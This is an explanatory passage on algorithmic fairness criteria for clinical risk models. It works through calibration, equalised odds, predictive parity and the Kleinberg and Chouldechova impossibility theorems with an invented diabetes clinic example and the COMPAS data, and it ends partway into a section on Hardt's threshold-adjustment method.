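# Calibration, equalised odds and unequal base rates: what the fairness impossibility theorems imply for clinical risk models

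## What do calibration, equalised odds and base rate mean?

A clinical risk model estimates the chance that a patient has a disease, or will develop one, from facts such as age, weight and blood results. Researchers check these models for fairness by comparing how they perform in different groups of patients, such as men and women or people of different ethnic origins. They use several statistical tests, and each seems like one that a good model should pass. But when the disease is more common in one group than in the other, a model cannot pass them all, except in special cases. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) prove this for different sets of tests.

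### From patient to score to action

The model turns a patient's features into a risk score, a probability between 0 and 1. To act on the score, someone must choose a threshold and an action. Patients who score at or above the threshold are "flagged" and receive the action, and the others do not.

The ADNEX model estimates, before surgery, how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, describe a commonly recommended threshold of 10%. The surgeon operates extensively at or above it and conservatively below it. Choosing 10% means accepting up to nine needless extensive operations for every malignant tumour treated that way. Among 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, 578 scored at or above the threshold. Of those, 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 a benign one. The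 other 20 women with cancer scored below it. A different threshold would have produced different mistakes from the same scores, and clinicians from several countries thought anything from 5% to 40% could be reasonable.

ADNEX is a diagnostic model, since the tumour is already malignant or benign when the model runs. Prognostic models predict something that has not happened yet. SCORE2, for instance, estimates a European adult's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. The *base rate* is the share of a group that counts as a case. For a diagnostic model this is prevalence, the share who have the condition now, and for a prognostic model it is incidence, the share of those still free of the condition who will develop it within a stated time.

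Two groups can have very different rates of existing disease but the same rate of new disease. Suppose 70% of one group and 50% of another have high blood pressure today. For a model that detects high blood pressure, the groups' base rates differ by 20 percentage points. If one in five of the remaining people in each group develops it over the next five years, the groups' base rates are equal for a model that predicts new cases.

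### Two groups, one test

The running example is an invented clinic that treats 2,000 people with type 2 diabetes, 1,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B. Hypertension (high blood pressure) affects 70% of group A and 50% of group B. In both groups, the clinic's model flags 80% of the patients with hypertension and correctly leaves 70% of those without it unflagged. A confusion table for each group counts patients by whether they have hypertension and whether the model flagged them.

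Group A, base rate 70%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 560 true positives | 140 false negatives | 700 |
| No hypertension | 90 false positives | 210 true negatives | 300 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

Group B, base rate 50%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 400 true positives | 100 false negatives | 500 |
| No hypertension | 150 false positives | 350 true negatives | 500 |
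| Total | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

All the usual rates come from dividing one number in these tables by another.

| Rate | What it divides | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | true positives by all with hypertension | 560/700 = 80% | 400/500 = 80% |
| False positive rate | false positives by all without hypertension | 90/300 = 30% | 150/500 = 30% |
| Specificity | true negatives by all without hypertension | 210/300 = 70% | 350/500 = 70% |
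| Positive predictive value (PPV) | true positives by all flagged | 560/650 = 86% | 400/550 = 73% |
| Negative predictive value | true negatives by all not flagged | 210/350 = 60% | 350/450 = 78% |
| Flagging rate | all flagged by everyone | 650/1,000 = 65% | 550/1,000 = 55% |

The model therefore has the same error rates in both groups, but a flag means something different in each. Among flagged patients, 86% in group A have hypertension, compared with 73% in group B. Among unflagged patients, 40% in group A have hypertension, compared with 22% in group B, so an all-clear is less reliable in group A.

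Sensitivity and the false positive rate are each calculated within one row of the table, among people with the same true condition, so the number of people in the other row doesn't affect them. Each predictive value is calculated down a column, which combines both rows, so it depends on their relative sizes. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with invented tables for people on parole. It starts with a table for women, then doubles the row of those who reoffended to make a table for men, leaving the other row unchanged. The false positive and false negative rates both stay at 40%. The share of wrong predictions falls from 40% to 25% among those predicted to reoffend, and rises from 40% to 57% among those predicted not to.

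Doctors know the same effect from diagnostic tests, where it can be much larger. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* gives the example of a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Its PPV is 82% if half the population is ill and 19% if one person in twenty is.

The clinic's equal error rates are an assumption, though, and a convenient one. Real tests often perform differently where a disease is more common, partly because the mix of patients differs too. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which sensitivity or specificity varied with prevalence about a third of the time. Specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each extra percentage point of prevalence. The same article gives an example close to the clinic's own subject. A positive exercise test for coronary artery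 disease was 17 times as common in people with the disease as in people without it when their systolic blood pressure was 100 to 140 mm Hg, but only 3.8 times as common when it was above 140. (For the clinic's model the corresponding figure is 80% over 30%, or about 2.7, in both groups.)

### The five criteria

A fairness criterion requires one of these quantities, or something like it, to be equal across groups. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, found 62 fairness metrics in 41 studies, only 18 of them designed for health care. Five criteria are enough to explain the impossibility results and the arguments around them. In the formulas below, $Y$ is 1 for a patient with the condition and 0 for one without, $S$ is the risk score, $\hat{Y}$ is 1 for a flagged patient and 0 otherwise, and $G$ is the patient's group.

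*Calibration within groups* requires scores to be accurate as probabilities, in each group separately:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s,\, G=g) = s \quad \text{for every score } s \text{ and each group } g$$

If a risk score is calibrated within each group, 60% of the group A patients who score 0.6 have the condition, and so do 60% of the group B patients who score 0.6. If it isn't, the doctor has reason to complain. Suppose 70% of the group A patients with a score of 0.6 are ill, compared with 50% of the group B patients with that score. The doctor then needs to know a patient's group to interpret the score and, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, has a clear incentive to treat two people with the same score differently.

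*Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Framingham Offspring Risk Score, which predicts type 2 diabetes, overestimated risk for non-Hispanic White people and underestimated it for non-Hispanic Black people. Chouldechova uses "calibration" for a weaker condition, that people with the same score are ill equally often in both groups, whether or not the score matches that frequency. This report always uses the word in the stricter sense.

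*Class balance* also concerns scores, but starts from the patient's true condition:

$$E[S \mid Y=y,\, G=A] = E[S \mid Y=y,\, G=B] \quad \text{for } y=1 \text{ and } y=0$$

The average score among people who have the condition should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score among people who do not have it. If this requirement is violated, a patient in group B with hypertension could fairly object that people in group A who are no more hypertensive get higher scores and therefore a better chance of treatment.

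The clinic's model only issues flags, but one can turn the flags into calibrated scores by giving each patient the frequency from the tables. In group A that means 0.86 with a flag and 0.40 without, and in group B 0.73 and 0.22. People with hypertension then score 0.769 on average in group A and 0.626 in group B, and people without it 0.538 and 0.374. Class balance fails by a wide margin. (The difference between the two averages within a group is the *discrimination slope*, a rough measure of how far apart a model places the ill and the well. It comes to about 0.23 in group A and 0.25 in group B.)

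*Equalised odds* carries the same idea over from scores to flags. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined it as

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y,\, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y,\, G=B) \quad \text{for } y=1 \text{ and } y=0$$

With $y=1$ this means equal sensitivity, and with $y=0$ it means an equal false positive rate. Chouldechova calls it error-rate balance. The clinic's model satisfies it. If sensitivity were lower in group B, the clinic would miss a larger share of that group's hypertension cases, and those patients would go without care. If the false positive rate were higher, patients in group B would have more needless appointments. Doctors who get many false alarms also begin to ignore the real ones, which Chakradeo and colleagues call alert fatigue. Hardt and colleagues also proposed a looser version, equal opportunity, which keeps only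 one of the two requirements. In a clinic that looks for disease, that requirement is equal sensitivity.

*Predictive parity* turns the conditional probability round and asks what a flag is worth:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1,\, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1,\, G=B)$$

That is equal PPV, and the clinic's model doesn't meet it, because its PPV is 86% in group A and 73% in group B. Flagged patients in group B might object that more than a quarter of them have further tests that find nothing. Their doctor may start to take flags in that group less seriously.

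Much of the literature on these criteria grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores American criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their White counterparts to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica had compared false positive rates and Northpointe had compared PPV, and both had their figures right.

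*Equal flagging rates*, which the computer science literature calls demographic or statistical parity, ignores the true condition altogether:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)$$

Demographic parity requires a model to flag the same share of each group. At the clinic, the model flags 65% of group A and 55% of group B, so group B could complain that it receives less of whatever follows a flag. This is a strange requirement for a disease with unequal base rates, because a perfect model would fail it by flagging exactly the 70% of group A and the 50% of group B who have hypertension. Hardt and colleagues add that a model can meet the requirement while flagging the right people in one group and the wrong people in the other. Demographic parity makes more sense if there is reason to distrust the diagnoses, for example because one group has had less access to doctors.

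Only some of these criteria depend on the base rate. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) shows that when prevalence changes within the groups but the model's sensitivity and false positive rate do not, equalised odds still holds whatever the change, while predictive parity and equal flagging may not. A clinic could therefore lose predictive parity without changing its model if hypertension became more common in one group.

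### Scores and thresholds

Calibration and predictive parity are easy to confuse, since both ask how often a prediction comes true. But calibration applies to every score separately, and predictive parity to everyone above a threshold lumped together. A model can have either without the other. Suppose the clinic replaces its model with one that gives three possible scores:

| Score | Group A: patients | of whom hypertensive | Group B: patients | of whom hypertensive |
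|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 540 | 200 | 180 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 120 | 400 | 240 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 40 | 400 | 80 |

Every score in the table is exactly right in both groups. For example, 90% of the people with a score of 0.9 are hypertensive in both A and B. At a threshold of 0.5, the clinic flags 800 people in group A, of whom 660 are hypertensive, so PPV is 82.5%. In group B it flags 600, of whom 420 are hypertensive, so PPV is 70%. The PPVs differ because PPV averages over the flagged patients, most of whom score 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B. Chouldechova gives this as the general reason why accurate scores can produce different PPVs: the scores can be distributed differently in the two groups.

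Conversely, a model can have predictive parity without being calibrated. If it gives every flagged patient a score of 0.95, but 80% of flagged patients in each group are ill, it has predictive parity even though those scores are too high in both groups.

Error rates change with the threshold, so statisticians often judge a model across all thresholds at once. The usual tool is the *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic), which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. With the three-score model in group A, flagging only the patients who score 0.9 catches 77% of the hypertensive people and wrongly flags 20% of the others. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 raises those figures to 94% and 47%. In group B, the figures are 36% and 4% at a threshold of 0.9, and 84% and 36% at 0.6. At each threshold, sensitivity and the false positive rate differ considerably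 between the groups, so the model does not satisfy equalised odds, although it is calibrated.

The area under the curve, or *AUC*, summarises the curve in a single number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The three-score model has an AUC of 0.82 in group A and 0.79 in group B.

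AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it doesn't measure whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX score by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, but no woman would then reach the threshold for extensive surgery. In their data, the unaltered scores had an AUC of 0.91, yet 23% more women had cancer than the scores implied.

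## Why can no imperfect model meet all the criteria when base rates differ?

The clinic's flag-only model had equal error rates but unequal PPVs, and its three-score model was calibrated but had unequal error rates. More data or a better algorithm would not have let either model meet every criterion unless it made prediction perfect. A calibrated model's average score in each group equals that group's base rate, so the average must be higher in group A than in group B. A perfect model would score every patient with hypertension 1 and everyone else 0, so the averages would differ only because hypertension is more common in group A. An imperfect model cannot separate the patients exactly, so the average score among patients with hypertension, among those without it, or both will differ between the groups.

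### From admissions tests to COMPAS

American psychologists met the same conflict in the 1970s, when trying to decide whether admissions and hiring tests were fair. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the question to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which outlawed racial discrimination by larger employers and by universities that took federal money. Researchers then needed to define a discriminatory test. T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service proposed calling a test biased if its predictions were consistently too high or too low for one group, a standard close to calibration. Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported schools and found little bias of this kind.

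Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a definition should look at how colleges and employers use a test, and not only at its predictions. Under Thorndike's alternative, the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, should be the same in each group. (For the clinic's flags, the equivalent ratio is 650/700, or 0.93, in group A and 550/500, or 1.10, in group B.)

In the same year Richard Darlington restated these definitions in terms of the correlations between group and outcome ($r_{GY}$), test score and outcome ($r_{SY}$), and group and test score ($r_{GS}$). Cleary's definition becomes $r_{GS} = r_{GY}/r_{SY}$, and Thorndike's becomes $r_{GS} = r_{GY}$. Darlington added a definition under which group makes no difference to the score among people with the same outcome, which becomes $r_{GS} = r_{GY} \times r_{SY}$. If $r_{GY}$ is 0.2 and $r_{SY}$ is 0.5, a fair test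 needs a correlation with group of 0.4 under Cleary's definition, 0.2 under Thorndike's and 0.1 under the one Darlington added. The three values agree only if the test predicts perfectly ($r_{SY}=1$) or group and outcome are unrelated ($r_{GY}=0$). Kleinberg and colleagues arrived at the same two exceptions 45 years later. Darlington's version was less general, as Hutchinson and Mitchell believe that the correlation formulas hold only when the variables follow a joint normal distribution.

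By 1976 the testing literature contained most of the modern criteria. Nancy Cole had proposed equal sensitivity, Linn had described predictive parity, and Petersen and Novick had described equalised odds. Hunter and Schmidt wrote that year that two such definitions "almost invariably conflict" (quoted in Long, 2020, *Fairness in machine learning*). Research then stopped. Nobody had found a technical reason to prefer one definition, and several researchers had concluded that the choice depended on values. Cole wrote in 2001 that about thirty years of work had produced no clear procedure for avoiding unfairness.

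ProPublica revived the subject in 2016 with its analysis of COMPAS. Its reporters followed 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, counted scores of 5 or more out of 10 as high-risk, and searched public records for new arrests within two years (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). Their tables contained a mistake that nobody pointed out until *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019). For people scored after April 1, 2014, the records covered less than two years. ProPublica correctly dropped those who had not reoffended but kept 998 who had, which inflated the base rates.

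| | Black, ProPublica | White, ProPublica | Black, Barenstein | White, Barenstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (recorded reoffending) | 51% | 39% | 43% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 28% | 49% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% | 55% | 49% |

The correction barely changed the difference in error rates. It couldn't change the false positive rates, because the extra 998 people had all reoffended. PPV fell in both groups and the gap grew from about four percentage points to six, so Northpointe's claim of equal reliability looks a little weaker in the corrected data.

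COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities, so one can directly check only the weaker kind of calibration, in which defendants with the same score reoffend equally often in each group. Chouldechova found that the scores roughly met this condition, although ProPublica noted that Black defendants reoffended somewhat more often than White defendants in each of the low, medium and high categories. Error rates were unequal when a score of 5 counted as high-risk, and Chouldechova also found a large imbalance with a much stricter cut-off.

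Several researchers at first hoped to repair the score. "We thought, can we fix it?" Kleinberg recalled in ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, published that December. By then, four groups working separately had concluded that nobody could fix it as long as the two populations had different recorded reoffending rates.

### Why calibration and class balance collide

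Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem covers almost any way of producing scores. A model sorts patients into bins according to their features and gives everyone in a bin the same score. It may split patients with identical features between bins at random. If the scores satisfy calibration within groups and both halves of class balance, then either the two groups have the same base rate or the features allow perfect prediction.

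The proof is mostly arithmetic. The three-score model gives 200 patients in group A a score of 0.6. Their scores add up to 200 × 0.6 = 120, and because the model is calibrated, 120 of them have hypertension. The total score also equals the number of cases at every other score, and therefore in the whole group. In group A the scores add up to 540 + 120 + 40 = 700, and 700 people have hypertension. Dividing both totals by the size of the group shows that the average score equals the base rate, $p$.

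Now split that average in two. Let $x$ be the average score of people without the condition and $y$ the average score of people with it. They make up shares $1-p$ and $p$ of the group, so

$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p$$

Calibration alone allows $x$ and $y$ to differ between groups. Class balance requires them to be the same, which leaves the clinic with two equations in two unknowns:

$$0.3x + 0.7y = 0.7 \quad \text{(group A)}$$

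$$0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 \quad \text{(group B)}$$

The equation for group B gives $x = 1 - y$. Substituting this into the equation for group A gives $0.3 + 0.4y = 0.7$, so $y = 1$ and $x = 0$.

Any other pair of unequal base rates leads to the same answer, as one can see by rearranging the general equation:

$$x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y)$$

The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of having the condition, which are 7 to 3 in group A and 1 to 1 in group B. If the odds differ but $x$ and $y$ do not, the equation can hold in both groups only when $1-y$ is zero. On a graph, each base rate gives a straight line through the point $x=0$, $y=1$, and lines for different base rates have different slopes, so they meet only at that point. Since no score can be above 1 or below 0, an average of $y=1$ means that everybody with the condition scores exactly 1, and an average of $x=0$ means that everybody without it scores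 exactly 0, so the model must predict perfectly.

Suppose an imperfect model gives hypertensive patients an average score of 0.75 in both groups, which is 0.25 short of a perfect score. In group A, the shortfall adds up to 700 × 0.25 = 175. Calibration requires the group's scores to total 700, so the missing 175 must go to the 300 people without hypertension, who then average 0.58. In group B, the shortfall is 500 × 0.25 = 125, spread over 500 people without hypertension, who average 0.25. People without hypertension therefore score more than twice as high on average in group A as in group B, although hypertensive patients have the same average score in both.

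Every calibrated model for the clinic obeys the same two equations, however good or bad it is.

| Calibrated model | A: without hypertension | A: with | B: without hypertension | B: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the group's base rate | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two scores, made from the flags | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Three scores | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Perfect prediction | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

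The proof doesn't require each score to be right, only the average score in each group. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, point out that even this is more than necessary, in connection with a 2024 result by Stewart and colleagues. Suppose a model overestimates the average risk by the same amount, $c$, in both groups. Then $x + p(y-x) = p + c$ in each. Subtracting one equation from the other removes $c$ and leaves $y - x = 1$, which again means perfect prediction. A clinic therefore can't avoid the theorem by accepting an equal bias in both groups.

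### The exceptions, and what makes no difference

Perfect prediction satisfies all the criteria because everyone with the condition scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, regardless of group. This is possible only if people with the same recorded features either all have the condition or all lack it, and risk models are built mainly for situations where that is not the case.

Equal base rates are a more realistic exception. Both groups then have the same line on the graph, so they can share any point on it. The simplest way to do so is to give everyone the base rate as a score, which satisfies every condition but doesn't distinguish between patients. More useful scores may also satisfy them, but equal base rates don't guarantee it. If half of each group has a disease but the available tests work better in the first group, a calibrated model might give scores of 0.9 and 0.1 in the first group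 and 0.6 and 0.4 in the second, with each score going to half of the group. The average score among people with the disease would then be 0.82 in the first group and 0.52 in the second.

Finding scores that are both informative and balanced can be difficult even in this favourable case. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if patients with the same features must all get the same score, deciding whether any balanced scores exist, apart from one score for everyone, is NP-complete, so no known fast method works on every dataset. When balanced scores do exist, they usually discriminate less well than the best calibrated scores.

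The theorem holds whether or not the model uses a patient's group. In the main version, Kleinberg and colleagues let a model use a patient's features but not the group. They then cover the other case by making two copies of every combination of features, one for each group, so that the features reveal group membership. The proof still holds because it depends only on the scores people receive. Neither removing ethnicity from a model nor adding it therefore removes the conflict. COMPAS, as Long notes, does not use race as an input. The theorem also applies however the scores are produced, so a doctor who estimates probabilities from experience is subject to the same constraint as an algorithm.

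The theorem also applies to any set of features, groups and recorded diagnoses, regardless of how the data came about or whether the diagnoses are correct.

Kleinberg and colleagues give a medical example. Suppose more women than men carry a disease, and a test estimates each person's probability of being a carrier. Then either the estimates are systematically too high or too low for at least one sex, or carriers or non-carriers of one sex must get higher estimates on average than their counterparts of the other sex. They stress that this results from the difference in base rates, not from anything particular to medicine.

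To put invented numbers on it, let 2% of women and 1% of men be carriers, and let carriers of both sexes average 0.5 on a calibrated test. Women who are not carriers then average 0.010 and men who are not carriers average 0.005. The ratio is about two to one, much as in the clinic, but the difference is only half a percentage point. An exact theorem treats that as a failure just as it does the clinic's gap of 33 points. (There is an approximate version too, in which nearly satisfying the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.)

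### The same conflict for flags

Chouldechova proved a corresponding result for flags, using an equation that links sensitivity, false positive rate, PPV and base rate.

One can derive it from a confusion table. In a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$, there are $pN$ people with the condition and $(1-p)N$ without it. The numbers of true and false positives are therefore

$$TP = \text{sensitivity} \times pN, \qquad FP = FPR \times (1-p)N$$

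where $FPR$ is the false positive rate. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of false to true positives is

$$\frac{FP}{TP} = \frac{1-PPV}{PPV}$$

Substituting the two counts into this ratio and solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's identity:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times \text{sensitivity}$$

If PPV and sensitivity are the same in two groups, the last two factors are the same as well. The first factor is the odds of having the condition, and it differs whenever the base rates do. The false positive rates must then differ too, unless one of the other factors is zero.

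Suppose the clinic requires a PPV of 80% and a sensitivity of 80% in both groups. The product of the last two factors is then 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Multiplying this by each group's odds gives a false positive rate of 47% in group A and 20% in group B. The counts are as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 560 | 400 |
| False negatives | 140 | 100 |
| False positives | 140 | 100 |
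| True negatives | 160 | 400 |
| False positive rate | 140/300 = 47% | 100/500 = 20% |

In both groups, one flagged patient in five is a false alarm. Group A has a higher false positive rate because it has more flagged patients, and so more false alarms, and fewer people without hypertension. Long explains the COMPAS figures in the same way. Of the defendants who did not reoffend, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants were false positives, compared with 349 of 1,488 White defendants.

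Flags with equal PPV can also differ greatly in how informative they are. In group B a flag raises a patient's probability of hypertension from 50% to 80%, but in group A it raises it only from 70% to 80%. To lower group A's PPV to 80% without losing sensitivity, the clinic would have to accept a worse test for that group than its original flags.

The identity can also show where the imbalance in COMPAS came from. In ProPublica's counts, the false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. The odds of reoffending were 1.63 times as high and the sensitivity was 1.38 times as high, while the slightly better PPV for Black defendants multiplied the ratio by 0.85. Unequal base rates therefore account for much but not all of the imbalance. If both groups had had the overall PPV of 61.4% and the overall sensitivity of 62.6%, the false positive rates would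 still have been 42% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants.

The identity guarantees that PPV, sensitivity or the false positive rate must differ between the groups, but it doesn't determine which group has the higher false positive rate. Long states as a general rule that, for calibrated predictors with a common threshold, it is the group with the higher base rate. This is reliable when the model works about equally well in both groups, but it can fail otherwise. A model that predicts perfectly in group A and imperfectly in group B can be calibrated in both, yet group A, which has the higher base rate, will have no false positives. Equal PPV doesn't settle the direction either. The clinic could hold PPV at 80% and the false positive rate at 20% in both groups if it accepted a sensitivity of 34% in group A and 80% in group B.

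Adjusting a model to meet one criterion can therefore make it fail another. After changing the base rate in their parole example, Berk and colleagues adjusted the predictions for men so that a prediction of success was wrong 40% of the time, as it was for women. The men's false negative rate then fell from 40% to 20%, while the women's remained at 40%.

### What each theorem rules out

The two theorems are close relatives, but neither simply restates the other.

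| | Kleinberg and colleagues | Chouldechova |
|---|---|---|
| What they compare | Scores | Flags at one threshold |
| Criteria that conflict | Calibration within groups and class balance | Predictive parity and equalised odds |
| Exceptions | Equal base rates, or perfect prediction | Equal base rates, no false positives, or no true positives |

Smola and Smola spell out the exceptions to Chouldechova's result, and one of them allows a model that is far from perfect. Suppose the clinic flags only patients with unmistakable hypertension. It catches 40% of the cases in each group, misses the other 60% and flags nobody without hypertension. Sensitivity is then 40%, the false positive rate is zero and PPV is 100% in both groups, so the flags satisfy predictive parity and equalised odds despite the unequal base rates.

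This exception doesn't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, because predictive parity applies only to flagged patients, while calibration also applies to unflagged ones. Of the 720 unflagged people in group A, 420 have hypertension, so their calibrated score is 0.58. Of the 800 unflagged people in group B, 300 have hypertension, so theirs is 0.375. The average score of hypertensive patients is then 0.75 in group A and 0.625 in group B, so class balance fails.

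The first theorem also has a limit. A calibrated model can have equal error rates in both groups at a single threshold, although people often summarise the theorem as ruling this out. Take the calibrated scores made from the clinic's original flags, which are 0.86 and 0.40 in group A and 0.73 and 0.22 in group B. A threshold of 0.5 flags exactly the same people as the original flags did, so the scores satisfy equalised odds at that threshold.

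When base rates differ, calibrated scores from an imperfect model cannot give both groups the same sensitivity and false positive rate at every threshold. The average score of a set of patients equals the share of them who score above a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If both rates matched at every threshold, the groups would therefore have the same average score among patients with the condition, and the same average among patients without it. The theorem rules out this class balance. At a threshold of 0.8, for instance, the clinic's scores flag hypertensive patients in group A but nobody in group B, so sensitivity differs. Even at 0.5, the flags' positive predictive values differ between the groups, as Chouldechova's identity requires.

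The conflict between PPV and error rates is therefore more directly relevant to a hospital that acts at one agreed threshold. The calibration result matters more when different doctors use the score with different thresholds, or when patients see it as a probability.

### Any two of independence, separation and sufficiency

Smola and Smola give a broader version that also covers demographic parity. Its three terms are standard in the computer science literature and describe the whole range of scores rather than a single threshold.

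*Independence* means that the scores have the same distribution in both groups, so the model flags the same share of each group at any threshold. *Separation* means that the scores have the same distribution in both groups among people with the condition, and among people without it. It amounts to equalised odds at every threshold, and is stricter than class balance, which compares only averages. *Sufficiency* means that at any given score, the condition is equally common in both groups. This is the weaker kind of calibration that Chouldechova uses.

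When base rates differ, no score that is useful but imperfect can have any two of these properties.

Take independence and separation first. If sensitivity and the false positive rate are the same in both groups, the share of a group that the model flags is

$$FPR + p \times (\text{sensitivity} - FPR)$$

For the clinic's original flags, this gives 30% + 0.7 × 50% = 65% in group A and 30% + 0.5 × 50% = 55% in group B. The difference between the groups is the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between sensitivity and the false positive rate. It disappears only if the model flags people with and without hypertension at the same rate. If that is true at every threshold, the score contains no information about who has hypertension.

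Independence and sufficiency are even harder to reconcile, because even a perfect score cannot satisfy both when base rates differ. If the same share of each group receives each score, and patients with the same score have hypertension equally often in both groups, then the two groups must have the same overall rate of hypertension. But 70% of group A has hypertension, compared with 50% of group B.

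A score can satisfy both separation and sufficiency only if it perfectly distinguishes people with hypertension from those without it. If we replace each score with the frequency of hypertension among people who have that score, the new scores are calibrated in both groups. Separation ensures that they also satisfy class balance, so by the earlier proof they must predict perfectly.

Much of this was already in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a 2023 textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. Smola and Smola strengthen the textbook's result on separation and sufficiency by showing that perfect scores are the only exception. Independence also conflicts with calibration, so a clinic that gives up equalised odds to keep its scores calibrated cannot have equal flagging rates at every threshold instead.

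### Why passing a checklist does not certify fairness

The theorems so far concern criteria that conflict. The Pokémon theorem, which gives Smola and Smola's paper its title, applies even when a model satisfies every criterion on a list. If the two groups' data still differ in some way, the model fails some other criterion. The name comes from the slogan "gotta catch 'em all".

A criterion here compares the average of some quantity in the two groups, such as the share of patients flagged. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients. In one, 300 score 0.2, 400 score 0.5 and 300 score 0.8. In the other, the numbers are 400, 200 and 400. The average score is 0.5 in both groups, so comparing average scores would miss the difference in how many patients score 0.8.

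Even with that comparison added to the list, two groups with different mixes of patients can meet every criterion if there are enough kinds of patient. Suppose the list has $m$ criteria. Start with two identical groups and change how common each kind of patient is in one of them. To keep meeting the criteria, the changes must leave all $m$ averages as they were, and the shares must still add up to 100%, which makes $m+1$ equations. With $m+2$ kinds of patient to adjust, there are more unknowns than equations, so some change satisfies them all.

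Smola and Smola prove the theorem geometrically. They represent the difference between the groups' data as a vector in a space that can have infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction in that space. A model passes a criterion if the difference is at right angles to the criterion's direction. If the groups differ but the model passes every criterion on the list, the difference is at right angles to all of their directions. The direction of the difference then gives one more criterion, which the model fails.

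They call this result an insufficiency rather than an incompatibility. An incompatibility means that a developer has to choose between criteria, because no model could satisfy them all. The insufficiency limits what someone can infer from a list of passed tests, without preventing a model from passing them. It holds even when base rates are equal and the classical conflicts disappear.

The two kinds of result are connected, however, because an infinite list of criteria can guarantee properties that a finite list cannot. For example, equal flagging rates at every possible threshold guarantee independence, and equal error rates at every threshold guarantee separation. When base rates are unequal, demanding two such guarantees at once leads to the conflicts between independence, separation and sufficiency.

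How worrying this is for a clinic depends on what it means by fairness. Under the theorem, a checklist should detect any difference between the groups' data. Few patient groups would be identical in this sense, and a risk model often needs to use differences in age or blood results. Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a difference matters depends on the application. They also note that a finite list is enough if the data can take only a limited number of values, or if someone cares only about a fixed set of averages. A clinic that wants equal sensitivity and equal PPV at one threshold can check both.

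A short list of criteria may also detect most of the difference between groups in practice. In the COMPAS data, the two best criteria detected all but 10% of the difference between Black and White defendants, on a standard squared measure of the distance between distributions. Two income datasets needed 12 and 30 criteria to reach the same level. However, these criteria were abstract combinations of features that Smola and Smola computed from the data, not quantities that a hospital would normally report, such as sensitivity or PPV.

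## Which criteria can be met together, and at what cost?

A model can have equal error rates across groups even when their base rates differ, although people often take the impossibility theorems to mean that it cannot. The clinic's original flags satisfied equalised odds, and so would flags assigned by lottery, though those would be useless. The theorems rule out only certain combinations of criteria. A clinic therefore needs to know how good its flags can be if it insists on one criterion, and which other criteria it can still meet.

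### Equal error rates from any score

Hardt and colleagues gave a method for achieving equalised odds with a score that violates it. The method keeps the model and changes only the rule that turns scores into flags. It needs each patient's score and group, and past data on who turned out to have the condition.

The method starts from each group's ROC curve. A single threshold gives one point on the curve, and a clinic can reach points below the curve by choosing between thresholds at random. If it applies a strict threshold to a random half of its patients and a lenient one to the rest, its sensitivity and false positive rate will each be halfway between those of the two thresholds. By varying the thresholds and the share of patients assigned to each, the clinic can reach the whole region between the curve and the diagonal, where patients are flagged regardless of their scores.

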